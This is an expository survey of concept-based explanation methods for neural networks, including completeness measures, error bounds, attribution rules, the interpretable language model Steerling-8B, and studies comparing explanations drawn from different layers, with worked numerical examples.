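Suppose that "blade" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "engine" alone 0.3, and the two together 0.8. The blade adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The engine adds 0.3 or 0.2, so its value is 0.25. Shapley values always add up to the completeness of the full set, here 0.8. Interchangeable concepts receive equal values, and a concept that never raises the score receives zero. Averaging over orders also gives credit to a concept that is useful only in combination with others, as in an exclusive-or.

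Every set of concepts has its own completeness score, so calculating them all takes a lot of computation. Yeh and colleagues found 53 concepts in a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal. Those concepts form about nine quadrillion sets, so any practical calculation has to use a sample of the sets.

Of the four film-review concepts, blunt criticism, with words like "worst" and "awful", received a value of 0.280, and milder negative phrasing, with words like "not" and "too", received 0.306. A concept related to plot received 0.174 and enthusiastic praise 0.141. These values add up to 0.90, though they should add up to 0.97. The researchers then appended five typical fragments of one concept to every test review. Blunt criticism lowered the average score for "positive" from 0.516 to 0.103, while the milder phrasing lowered it only to 0.364.

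So the concept with the higher ConceptSHAP value had the smaller effect on the predictions. Yeh and colleagues suggest that its milder phrasing helps identify weakly negative reviews that blunt criticism misses. This would make the concept more useful for reproducing the network's accuracy over the whole dataset, even though it changes individual predictions less.

### Four errors and how they limit one another

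Kůr and colleagues define four errors, all measured against the network's own activations and outputs instead of the true labels. Each error is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared difference over all inputs. As before, e is the encoder, d the decoder and g the rest of the network.

| Error | Compares | With |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | the activations h(x) | the restored activations d(e(h(x))) |
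| Fidelity error | the network's output f(x) | the rebuilt output g(d(e(h(x)))) |
| Model completeness error | the network's output f(x) | the best prediction that any output map could make from the concept values |
| Attribution error | the network's output f(x) | a baseline plus the concepts' separate contributions |

Three short arguments connect them.

The completeness error is never larger than the fidelity error. The completeness error is the lowest error any output map can achieve, and the fidelity error is the error of one particular output map, the reused map g∘d.

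The fidelity error is never larger than the reconstruction error multiplied by a constant. That constant is the Lipschitz constant L of g, the largest factor by which g can magnify a difference between two sets of activations:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖.

Let z be the original activations and z′ the restored ones. The left side is the error in the rebuilt output, and the right side is L times the error in the activations. Since the inequality holds for each input, it also holds for the root mean squares.

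The attribution error is at most the fidelity error plus what Kůr and colleagues call the additivity error, which is the difference between the rebuilt output and the sum of the baseline and the contributions. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the attribution error is the distance from the network's output to that sum, and the fidelity error is the distance from the network's output to the rebuilt output.

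Together, these give

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error.

If L is small, accurate reconstruction guarantees an accurate rebuilt prediction, but the rebuilt prediction can also be accurate when reconstruction is poor. The bounds involving reconstruction do not apply to methods without a decoder, such as CME.

### One prediction worked through

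Take a layer with three channels, and two concepts with the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). For one input the activation is (3.2, 3.8, 2.1). The encoder finds the concept values 3 and 1, from which the decoder restores

3·(1, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 2) = (3, 4, 2).

The difference from the original is (0.2, −0.2, 0.1), a vector of length 0.3.

Suppose the class score is a weighted sum of the three channels, with weights (0.5, 0.25, −0.25). The network's score is 1.6 + 0.95 − 0.525 = 2.025. The score rebuilt from the concepts is 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.0, which is 0.025 lower.

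Each unit of the first concept adds 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 to the score, and each unit of the second adds 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The concepts have values of 3 and 1, so they contribute 2.25 and −0.25. These contributions sum exactly to the rebuilt score, so the additivity error is zero and the attribution error equals the fidelity error of 0.025.

For a weighted sum, L is the length of the weight vector, which here is √0.375 ≈ 0.61. The bound on the gap is therefore 0.61 × 0.3 ≈ 0.18, roughly seven times the actual gap. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the difference vector points along the weights. In this example the two are nearly at right angles, so most of the lost activation had no effect on the score.

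The completeness error cannot be judged from a single input. An output map that always answered 2.025 would be perfect here and useless elsewhere.

### The bounds on a real network

Kůr and colleagues checked the bounds on ResNet-50 with 25,000 ImageNet photographs, using half to find the concepts and half to measure the errors. They tried five kinds of concept autoencoder with 5, 25 or 50 concepts each. The bounds held every time but were loose. At the final-layer features, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit because, as in the example, most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the class scores. One stage earlier, where the activations still have 49 positions, the fidelity error was about a tenth of its limit, because the network averages over the positions and errors at different positions partly cancel.

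Calculating the completeness error requires the best possible output map, and there is no way to be sure of finding it by experiment. The researchers fitted new maps to the concept values, but the error was at most 9 percent lower than with the reused map, so the reused map was close to the best they could find.

For linear decoders, the contributions added up to the rebuilt score within rounding error. But the rebuilt score of the predicted class typically differed from the network's own score by about 6 logits, a large error. Contributions can therefore add up correctly even when the rebuilt score is a poor approximation of the network's. At most 50 concepts had to cover all 1,000 classes, so the error is weak evidence about methods that find concepts for one class at a time.

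### Measuring the importance of one concept

The contributions in the worked example could be calculated by multiplication only because the score is a weighted sum of the concept values. For other output maps, Kůr and colleagues analyse three rules for calculating contributions. Here, q(u) is the score that the output map gives to a list of concept values u.

- **Insertion** starts with every concept at zero, adds concept i and records the change in the score.
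- **Occlusion** starts with the full list, sets concept i to zero and records how far the score falls.
- **Gradient-times-input** multiplies the value of concept i by the slope of q with respect to that value.

In the example, q(u) = 0.75u₁ − 0.25u₂, and all three methods give 2.25 for the first concept. Insertion computes 2.25 − 0. Occlusion computes 2.0 − (−0.25), where −0.25 is the score without the concept. Gradient-times-input multiplies the slope, 0.75, by the concept's value, 3.

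They agree because q is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. One unit of a concept therefore always changes the score by the same amount, whatever the values of the other concepts. Adding a concept to an empty set changes the score by as much as removing it from the full set, and the slope is the same everywhere. The constant is the baseline, so the contributions and the baseline add up to the rebuilt score.

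The output map is affine whenever the decoder is affine and only the network's last linear layer follows, even if the encoder is complicated. PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders meet these conditions when applied to the final-layer features. The result holds for logits but generally not for probabilities, because the function that converts logits to probabilities is not affine.

At earlier layers, the rules can give very different results. If the score were the product of the two concept values, 3 × 1 = 3, insertion would assign each concept a contribution of 0, while occlusion and gradient-times-input would assign each a contribution of 3. The contributions would add up to 0 or 6 instead of 3.

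Kůr and colleagues use the curvature of q to bound the gap between the rebuilt score and the sum of the separate contributions. Let M be the fastest rate at which the slope of q can change, and let r be the Euclidean length of the vector of concept values. Over a distance r, q can differ from its linear approximation by at most Mr²/2. The separate contributions together can differ from the same approximation by at most another Mr²/2, so the gap is at most Mr².

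For an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder, this limit was hundreds of times larger than the actual attribution error. The gradient-times-input rule left gaps of at most 0.25 logits, while insertion reached 3.5 and occlusion 4.5. Going from 5 concepts to 50 made the rebuilt predictions more accurate but increased the gaps for insertion and occlusion. With occlusion, the sum of the contributions was sometimes closer to the network's score than the rebuilt score was, because the two errors partly cancelled. A small attribution error is therefore weak evidence unless the fidelity error is also small.

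Occlusion also depends on what zero means. In NMF, a value of zero means the concept is absent, whereas in PCA, which usually works on centred data, it means the concept is present in an average amount. Kumar and Ahuja add that deleting a concept may affect other concepts or produce activations unlike any that real inputs cause, in which case the network's response may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

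CRAFT measures importance with Sobol indices, which statisticians use to find out which inputs of a model make its output vary. Multiply each concept value by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the score, and repeat this many times. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Tᵢ = (average variance of the score when only the random factor for concept i changes) / (variance of the score when all the factors change).

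The numerator averages over many settings of the other factors, so Tᵢ includes the effects that concept i has only in combination with others. When concepts interact, each concept's index includes their shared effects, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

Sobol indices give different values from the other three rules even when the output map is affine. In the worked example, the score with random factors is 2.25m₁ − 0.25m₂, so the indices are 2.25²/(2.25² + 0.25²) = 0.988 and 0.012. The first contribution is nine times the size of the second, but the first index is 81 times the second, because variance scales with the square of the coefficient. Squaring also removes the sign, so the index doesn't show that the second concept lowers the class score. Sobol indices are useful for ranking concepts by influence, but they are not shares of the score.

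### How a flexible output map inflates completeness

Kůr and colleagues' definition of completeness allows any output map. One such map recovers the prediction exactly from Schmalwasser and colleagues' random concepts, so these concepts have no completeness error.

Kumar and Ahuja showed a similar effect with a fitted map by testing the measures themselves. They took a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects in the Caltech-101 photo collection and built three explanations whose ranking they knew in advance. The perfect explanation was the network's last layer, with one concept per class. Each concept vector pointed in the direction of its class's output weights, and the concept's importance was the length of that weight vector. For a worse explanation they replaced the importances with random numbers, and for the worst they also replaced the concept vectors with random ones.

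They compared three ways of rebuilding the prediction. One was Yeh and colleagues' two-layer map, with about a million trained parameters. Another was the reconstruction that ICE uses. The third was their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which trains nothing and rebuilds the score of class i as

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖuᵢₖ,

where uᵢₖ is the value of the class's concept k and αᵢₖ its importance. This uses exactly what a reader of the explanation would see. The table gives the share of images on which the rebuilt prediction named the same class as the network.

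| Output map | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted two-layer map | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Reconstruction, as in ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

With random concepts, the fitted map matched the network's answer almost every time. About a hundred random directions evidently preserved enough information for the fitted map to learn to identify the class, though a reader shown those concepts could not have identified it.

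The 9 percent for the perfect explanation has a different cause. Its concept values are the network's own class scores apart from scaling and a constant, so a map that recovers the right class exists, and training must have failed to find it. The training objective also affected the result. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the same kind of map to match the logits, it scored only 6.1 percent on the random concepts. A fitted map can therefore make concepts look better or worse than they are.

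ICE's reconstruction did not change when the importances were randomized because it never uses them. It is a useful measure of whether the concept values preserve the prediction, but it does not test the importances displayed beside the concepts.

In SURF's experiments, predictions rebuilt with random importances still matched the network's class 97.5 percent of the time, which shows that this test is easy to pass. Kumar and Ahuja therefore report two stricter measures. The first is the average error in the logits over all classes. The second is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to turn the rebuilt probabilities into the network's, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch. With random importances, this share was 0.862.

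They then applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts or subspaces per class. Here, ConceptSHAP refers to Yeh and colleagues' whole method, including the search for concepts. CDISCO finds concepts with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA.

| Method | Same class as the network | Misplaced probability | Average logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |
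| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. On a second task, estimating a person's age from a photograph, the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differed from the network's estimate by an average of 3.7 years, and CDISCO's differed by an average of 32.6 years.

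That verdict is harsh on some of the methods. ICE, CRAFT and MCD find the concepts for each class in images of that class, but SURF applies them to images of every class. Kumar and Ahuja name this as a main reason for the errors. An analyst who only wants to know why a network calls something a chain saw may not care how well the chain-saw concepts work on a picture of a lobster. SURF also uses importances as weights, although some of them were not designed for that. Using the Sobol indices from the worked example as weights would give a score of 0.988 × 3 + 0.012 × 1 = 2.98 instead of 2.0, even though the concepts allow a nearly perfect reconstruction.

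The benchmark is more convincing as evidence about what readers can do with an explanation. If people are likely to add up the concept importances they are shown, the total should be close to the network's score, and for most of these methods it is not. ConceptSHAP's poor result fits this reading, because its search selects concepts that work well with a two-layer map, and these may not work without one. Completeness depends on both the set of concepts and the output maps that the analyst allows.

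Adding a concept to an existing set cannot raise the model completeness error, because the best output map can ignore it. Under SURF, the map cannot ignore the added concept, so the score can get worse. As Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, the SURF scores of MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while those of ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or got worse. SURF applies only to the last linear layer, so it cannot be used to compare these methods at earlier layers.

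### A language model with a built-in remainder

The company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in February 2026. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, in blocks of 64. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model divides every prediction into concepts and a remainder. Unlike the methods above, this approach is part of the model during training.

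A concept module sits just before the output layer and splits the activations a for each token into three parts:

a = a_known + a_unknown + a_residual.

The known part is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 named concepts. An automated system labeled passages of the training text with these concepts, and training pushes the model to detect them. The unknown part is a weighted sum of vectors for about 100,000 other concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual is whatever remains after subtracting these two parts.

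Because the output layer is linear, the logit for a token y with output weights w_y splits in the same way:

logit of y = w_y·a_known + w_y·a_unknown + w_y·a_residual.

The known and unknown terms divide into individual concepts. In the later stages of training, Madsen and colleagues allow at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token, which keeps the list short enough to inspect. The sum is exact only because they define the residual as whatever the other terms leave out.

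What matters is the size of the residual. If K, U and R are the three terms of the logit, the share that they assign to concepts is

(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|).

The concepts accounted for an average of 85.1 percent of a prediction after the main training run, 87.6 percent after a second stage that added more mathematics and code, and 89.3 percent after training on instructions. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives the figure as over 84 percent.

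The formula for these shares ignores signs, so contributions that cancel still count in full. If K = 10, U = −8 and R = 2, the logit is 4 and the concept share is 18/20, or 90 percent, even though the residual is half of the logit. The formula also combines known and unknown concepts, so a share of 0.89 does not mean that named concepts explain 89 percent of a prediction.

It would not be surprising if the unknown concepts accounted for a large share of a prediction, because they are trained to reproduce whatever the named concepts leave out. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues build all 100,000 unknown vectors from 256 shared ones. As a result, many different combinations of unknown concepts produce the same activations, which makes it harder to attach meaning to any one unknown concept.

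The evidence on whether the model needs its residual is mixed. Guide Labs removed it from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. But Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models trained with and without a residual, and kept it because leaving it out reduced capability too much. The two findings are compatible. Training on the full model switched the residual off at random, up to 30 percent of the time, which would have made the model less dependent on it. Benchmark scores can also stay the same when the logits change.

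During instruction training, the concept share rose from 0.876 to 0.893, but the penalty for statistical dependence between the known and unknown concepts also rose, from 1.55 to 2.86. This suggests that the unknown concepts came to duplicate more of the information in the known ones.

### Complete sets of meaningless concepts

Concepts can be complete without making sense to anyone. If an analyst treats every channel of a layer as a concept, the reconstruction, fidelity and completeness errors are all zero, even though this explains nothing.

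Even when a small set of concepts has low error, another set can fit equally well and give a different explanation. In the worked example, replacing the two concept vectors with their sum, (1, 2, 2), and their difference, (1, 0, −2), gives the same restored activation, since 2·(1, 2, 2) + 1·(1, 0, −2) = (3, 4, 2). The rebuilt score is still 2.0, but the contributions are now 1.0 and 1.0 instead of 2.25 and −0.25. The original explanation has a dominant concept and a small negative contribution from the other, while the new one has two concepts of equal weight. All four errors are the same for both explanations, so they give no basis for choosing between them.

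Yeh and colleagues therefore search for concepts by rewarding both completeness and concept vectors that lie close to a group of similar patches and differ from one another. They suggest that if a highly complete set still makes no sense to people, the network may be basing its decisions on something hard to explain. The search may also have mixed understandable concepts together, as the sum and difference do in the example.

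The problem remains even when the names fit the evidence. Madsen and colleagues asked people to rate how well concept names fitted lists of characteristic words, on a scale from 1 to 5. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of closely related concepts 2.72. These ratings support the library of names, but the words came from the annotated text rather than from the model. To test the names against the model itself, an automated judge compared each name with the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most strongly. The average score was 3.81 after instruction training.

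A concept's name can also be accurate but incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to a logit would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept's value. The gender information could even improve the completeness score, but a reader who trusted the name would think that only sports had affected the prediction.

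## Do intermediate layers give better explanations than the final layer?

The network can be split exactly at any layer, so the full activations of any layer determine the prediction. An earlier layer cannot contain less information about the output than a later one, since the network computes the later layer from it. Comparing layers is meaningful only when an analyst compresses the activations into a limited set of concepts. The result then depends on how many concepts she allows, what kind of function maps them to the output, and which inputs she tests.

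In the two-channel layer, tigers, zebras, lions and cows are at the corners of a square. If the network has to classify animals as striped or not, a later layer could multiply the two channels, giving 1 for tigers and zebras and −1 for lions and cows. A single threshold on one concept at the later layer would then reproduce every decision, while a single threshold on one direction at the earlier layer would reproduce at most three-quarters of them.

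That gap disappears under other conditions, without any change to the network. If the output map may use two thresholds, the direction (1, 1) is enough at the earlier layer, because tigers have the value 2, zebras −2 and the plain animals 0. If the analyst tests only tigers and lions, the second channel and one threshold are enough.

An analyst may also want things other than fidelity. The product of the channels gives perfect fidelity but has the same value for a tiger and a zebra, which the earlier layer distinguishes. This finer detail may be informative but hard for people to recognise, so human understanding needs a separate test. Fidelity, detail and human understanding can each favour a different layer.

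Many image classifiers compute their final-layer features by averaging the activations of the last convolutional layer over all positions. Papers often call that convolutional layer "intermediate", but everything after it is linear, so explanations there have most of the advantages of explanations in the final layer. It is harder to compare the final layer with the layers before the last convolutional one.

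### Why concepts blend near the output

The last step of a classifier is linear, so training pushes the network to make the classes separable by flat boundaries. Differences among images of the same class do not help with this. In neural collapse, the final-layer features of each class converge towards a single point. If the collapse were complete, every photograph of a chain saw would have the same final-layer features, so the only concept to find in them would be "chain saw".

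Fel and colleagues describe a gradual collapse, in which the activations of a class merge from layer to layer and distinct concepts blend. Real networks evidently don't collapse fully, since MCD could still separate a police van's blue lights from its tyres in the last convolutional layer. However, MCD analyses each position separately and CRAFT analyses crops, and different parts of a photograph can have different activations even when whole photographs of the class have nearly the same features.

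CRAFT deals with blended concepts by going back to an earlier layer:

1. If the analyst cannot tell what a late-layer concept means, she keeps the 10 percent of crops with the highest values for it.
2. She computes the activations of those crops at an earlier layer and applies NMF to them.
3. Each new vector is a sub-concept, which she can split again at a still earlier layer.

ACE and ICE decompose the images of one class at a layer before the output. They in effect perform the first round of this procedure, with the class as the unclear concept.

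The result is a tree of increasingly specific groups of crops, but it does not break the class score down further. The late concept depends on the earlier activations through non-linear layers, so the values of its sub-concepts need not add up to its own value. An analyst can see what kinds of crop the concept covers, but not how the network combined them.

### Do people find sub-concepts clearer?

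Fel and colleagues tested the recursion on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 people with no particular knowledge of computer vision, all unpaid volunteers. In the first test, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that came from a different concept. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. In the second, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group suited it better.

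| Result | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, original concept | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concept | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The improvement in finding intruders is statistically significant for the non-experts (p = 0.043) but not for the experts (p = 0.18). The preference for sub-concepts is clear in both groups (p < 0.001).

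These results show that the sub-concepts are coherent, but they are weaker evidence that the earlier layer gives better explanations. A sub-concept covers part of a group that the analyst has already narrowed to its strongest tenth. Almost any sensible division of a varied group produces smaller groups whose members look more alike, and people will tend to match a crop to the narrower group. Neither test included the obvious control of splitting the same crops a second time at the late layer.

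The larger study of whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's answers did not vary the layer, so it does not fill this gap. It does show that concepts with heatmaps can be useful, at least on the husky and wolf task. CRAFT with heatmaps scored 1.53 on that task, where 1 is the score with no explanation, and the best heatmap method without concepts scored 1.34. The corresponding scores were 1.15 and 1.13 on fossil leaves, and 0.87 and 1.00 on foxes.

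### What late layers make easier

With an affine decoder, the contributions of concepts at the final-layer features add up exactly to the score computed from the reconstructed features, while at earlier layers they generally only approximate it. Fel and colleagues point out that gradient-based importance scores also get noisier further from the output, which was one of their reasons for replacing TCAV's measure with Sobol indices.

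*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that the right layer depends on the problem, but that the penultimate layer is commonly used. The usual argument for this choice is that later layers draw on larger areas of the image and represent more abstract concepts. Convention also influences the choice. For example, Kumar and Ahuja followed earlier studies in testing faithfulness at the final layer.

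*TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations from layers at different depths. It finds concepts with a variational autoencoder, a non-linear autoencoder that represents each input by a probability distribution instead of a single point, and rebuilds predictions with a reused output map. The published comparison covers the classes "Australian kelpie" and "Chihuahua" for ResNet-50 and "macaw" and "eagle" for Inception-v3, with both networks trained on ImageNet. It uses the deepest convolutional layer and three successively shallower ones, with 8, 16, 24 or 32 concepts at each.

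The Faith score used by Akpudo and colleagues averages two measures. Fidelity here reflects the size of the differences between the original and rebuilt outputs. Coherence, borrowed from signal processing, reflects how consistently the two sets of outputs rise and fall together. Faith was highest at the deepest layer and fell as the layers became shallower, while adding concepts improved it only marginally. The researchers conclude that deeper layers produce better features.

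The comparison is fairly well controlled, since the number of concepts, the extraction method and the classes stay the same. But the autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, not predictions. An earlier layer still contains many details that the network will later discard, and the autoencoder has to use some of its concepts to represent them. Any error it makes there also passes through more non-linear layers before the output.

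Neural collapse may also raise the late layer's score. Each autoencoder learned from images of a single class. If those images have nearly the same late-layer features, a few concepts can reconstruct them easily, and the late layer would score well partly because it has less variation to explain.

The coherence half of the score does little to resolve this. It ignores scale, so halving every rebuilt output would not change it, and ACE, ICE, CRAFT and TraNCE all scored 98 percent or more at the deepest layer. A cautious reading of the experiment is that a small set of concepts chosen for reconstruction reproduces the output better from a late layer. The difference between layers might be smaller for a set chosen to preserve the output.

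### Exact contributions at any layer

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, remove the problem of approximate sums by using a different kind of network. Each unit in a B-cos network computes

output = (w·x) · |cos(w, x)|ᴮ⁻¹,

where w is the unit's weight vector, scaled to length 1, cos(w, x) is the cosine of the angle between w and the input x, and B is a fixed number. There is no added constant. For any one input the cosine is just a number, so the unit computes a weighted sum whose weights depend on that input. A weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. Everything between a chosen layer and the output therefore reduces, for that input, to one set of weights.

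FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder, also without added constants, at the chosen layer and passes only the reconstructed activations to the rest of the network. The concepts' contributions therefore add up exactly to the logit, without a baseline. In one photograph of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3 percent of the "school bus" logit.

Even when a concept's contribution is exact, removing the concept can change the output by a different amount. Suppose two concepts with values 4 and 3 feed a unit with w = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2. The weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608. The weights for this input are 0.576 and 0.768, and each concept contributes 2.304. If the second concept is set to zero, the weighted sum becomes 2.4, the cosine 0.6 and the output 1.44. The output drops by 3.168, more than the second concept's contribution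 of 2.304, because removing that concept also lowers the weight on the first.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained the autoencoders on B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet, and kept the networks' weights fixed. All 1,000 classes share one set of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 32 are usually active at each position. Accuracy fell by less than 3 percent compared with the same B-cos network without an autoencoder. This figure excludes any accuracy lost by using a B-cos network instead of a standard one.

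The experiments also found that earlier layers needed more active concepts per image to reach the same accuracy. In the fourth of the transformer's ten blocks, even 32 active concepts per position gave low accuracy, so the team had to allow 64. This agrees with the trend in TraNCE, but in the two convolutional networks, part of the difference may arise simply because earlier layers have more positions, each of which can activate its own concepts.

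The team devised a consistency score to measure whether a concept responds to the same thing in different images. They trace the concept back to the pixels that activate it, describe those pixels with features from DINOv2, a separate image model, and compare the descriptions across images. A random concept scores about zero. In the third of DenseNet's four blocks, FaCT's concepts averaged 0.39, while the network's individual channels averaged 0.11. In ResNet-50's last block, the averages were 0.37 and 0.09.

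These figures come from two networks, so they cannot be used to rank the layers, but they show that concepts from before the last block of one network can be about as consistent as concepts from the last block of another. In a study of 38 volunteers, the score correlated positively with every participant's ratings, and strongly with those of 20. The study used only late-layer concepts, so it is less certain that the score is a good guide to early ones.

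The same volunteers rated the interpretability of 100 early and 100 late concepts on a five-point scale. They rated FaCT's concepts well above individual channels at both depths. Seeing which pixels activated a concept raised ratings most for early layers, by about half a point. Some early concepts, such as an upward curve, made little sense to people until they saw the marked pixels. The published chart of this effect covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less from images alone, and concepts selected for low ratings tend to score higher the second time anyway.

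Explanations of early layers may have looked poor partly because the standard importance measures work badly there. FaCT deleted concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly the logit and the accuracy fell. Both fell much more sharply when the concepts were ordered by their exact contributions than when they were ordered by gradients or Sobol indices, and the gap was widest at the earlier layers.

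However, deleting only a few concepts in the second of four blocks made accuracy plunge. The researchers traced this to a small group of concepts that contribute to every decision. Such concepts may be essential to the network and still explain nothing about why it classified a particular picture as a bus. When the researchers protected this group from deletion, the exact contributions still gave the better ordering.

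These results show that early-layer concepts can have exact contributions in networks built from B-cos units. An analyst with an ordinary trained network still has to approximate those contributions.

### Following one concept through the layers

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a labelled concept contributes to a class at each layer of an ordinary image classifier. It first applies integrated gradients, a method that moves a layer's activations in a straight line from zero to their actual values and adds up each activation's contribution to the change in the class logit. At any layer, these contributions sum to the difference between the actual logit and the logit when that layer's activations are zero. Visual-TCAV then keeps the positive contributions, rescales them, and counts only those in channels aligned with the concept's CAV and in parts of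 the image where the concept appears.

Across the last seven layers of ResNet50V2, Inception-v3 and VGG16, concept attributions averaged over 200 images per class were usually highest in the final layer. But "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes affected "golf ball" more at earlier layers, and in a network that classifies celebrities by gender, "lipstick" and "beard" already distinguished the classes well before the final layer. The layer where a concept mattered most varied with both the concept and the architecture.

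The general rise in attributions towards the output is hard to interpret. De Santis and colleagues say it happens because deeper units are more specific to particular classes. But if concepts and classes blend in the late layers, the CAV for "striped" may point partly towards "zebra", and its attribution would rise even if stripes mattered no more to the prediction. De Santis and colleagues also warn that attributions do not add up across concepts, because a car and its wheel can both receive credit for the same activations. Higher attributions at a layer therefore do not necessarily mean that its concepts explain more of the prediction.

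They tested the method by adding coloured letter tags to photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, then swapping the tags to see which networks relied on them. The attributions tracked that reliance better than TCAV scores did. But the test used only the last convolutional layer of each network, so it better supports comparing concepts within a layer than comparing one concept across layers.

The maps of where a concept appears show a trade-off. Earlier layers located church pews more finely, because each unit there responds to a smaller part of the image, but they barely recognised "car", which evidently takes more layers to represent.

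### Merging the layers

TCAV scores can vary so much between layers that the conclusion depends on which layer is chosen. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) merges a concept's CAVs from several layers into one to avoid this choice. A separate autoencoder for each layer compresses its CAVs to a common length. A second network is trained to move vectors for the same concept closer together and keep them away from vectors trained on random images. A third network combines them into a global vector, which the autoencoders' decoders convert back into a direction for each layer. The analyst then computes TCAV scores with these new directions.

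The table gives results for the class "zebra" in GoogleNet. The spread is the standard deviation of the scores across layers.

| Concept | Original mean | Original spread | Merged mean | Merged spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 | 0.185 | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.232 | 0.503 | 0.027 |
| Dotted | 0.463 | 0.218 | 0.373 | 0.019 |

The scores are much steadier across layers, but the third network's training directly penalises their variance. The smaller spread therefore shows that the training worked, but doesn't show that the scores are more accurate. Directions that gave 0.5 at every layer would reduce the penalty to zero, even though those scores would carry no information about zebras. A second training term discourages this by keeping the merged directions close to the originals, but He and colleagues give the variance term three times as much weight.

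Resistance to tampering is a more independent test. The researchers altered the example images for "dotted" so that their activations at one layer resembled those for "striped". The ordinary TCAV score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the merged score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over the layers, the merged score still rose from 0.37 to 0.53, so merging weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

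Some of the variation that GCAV removes may also be real. For example, a single steady score would hide how Rane and colleagues' skin-cancer network filtered out the lens artefact in its later layers, which an auditor would need to see. Merging makes most sense when the differences between layers come from noisy CAVs, but an analyst cannot tell from the scores alone whether they do.

### Direct comparisons

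In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) compared the fidelity of explanations from earlier layers with that of explanations from the final layer. Their network classifies photographs of celebrities as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair. They ran k-means on the activations at four layers and described each photograph by its cluster at each one. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the network's answer from those cluster numbers.

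| Clusters used | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| All layers, 5 clusters in the final one | 81% |
| All layers, 10 clusters in the final one | 88% |
| All layers, 15 clusters in the final one | about 90% |

The earlier layers seem to give better explanations, but the "final layer" here appears to be the classifier's output rather than its final-layer features. The class scores determine the answer exactly, so they would give 100 percent fidelity without any clustering. Fidelity fell to 71 percent because k-means reduced the scores to five clusters that did not match the five classes.

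The number of clusters also differed. The published examples imply at least 100 possible combinations of clusters in the three earlier layers, but the final layer had only five clusters. Adding five clusters to the final layer raised fidelity by 7 points, compared with 10 points from adding all the earlier layers. The experiment shows that a coarse description of the output benefits from more detail, but a finer description of the final layer might have provided that detail instead.

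*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses interventions at each layer of a language model to test the faithfulness of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. On logic questions from the LogiQA dataset, faithfulness peaked at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Of the models tested, only Gemma-2-2B did not peak at a mid-to-late layer. The paper suggests that faithfulness usually peaks before the last layers because those layers mostly format the output and choose the next token.

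If that is right, the penultimate layer may be a worse default for language models than for image classifiers. But the peaks are not sharply defined. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring layers differed by up to 0.3 on the faithfulness measure. The measure also concerns a model's written reasoning, so a layer that scores high on it may not be the one whose concepts best rebuild a prediction.

Both studies at least measure something about explanation. Researchers can also compare layers by training a new classifier on each layer's activations for another task and measuring its performance. Good performance, like a successful probe, does not show that the original network uses the information the classifier relies on.

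### Choosing a layer

For explaining an ordinary image classifier's class score with few concepts, the last convolutional layer or the final-layer features are a sensible place to start. Concept contributions there can add up exactly to the score, and both TraNCE and FaCT suggest that explanations from earlier layers need more concepts or lose fidelity.

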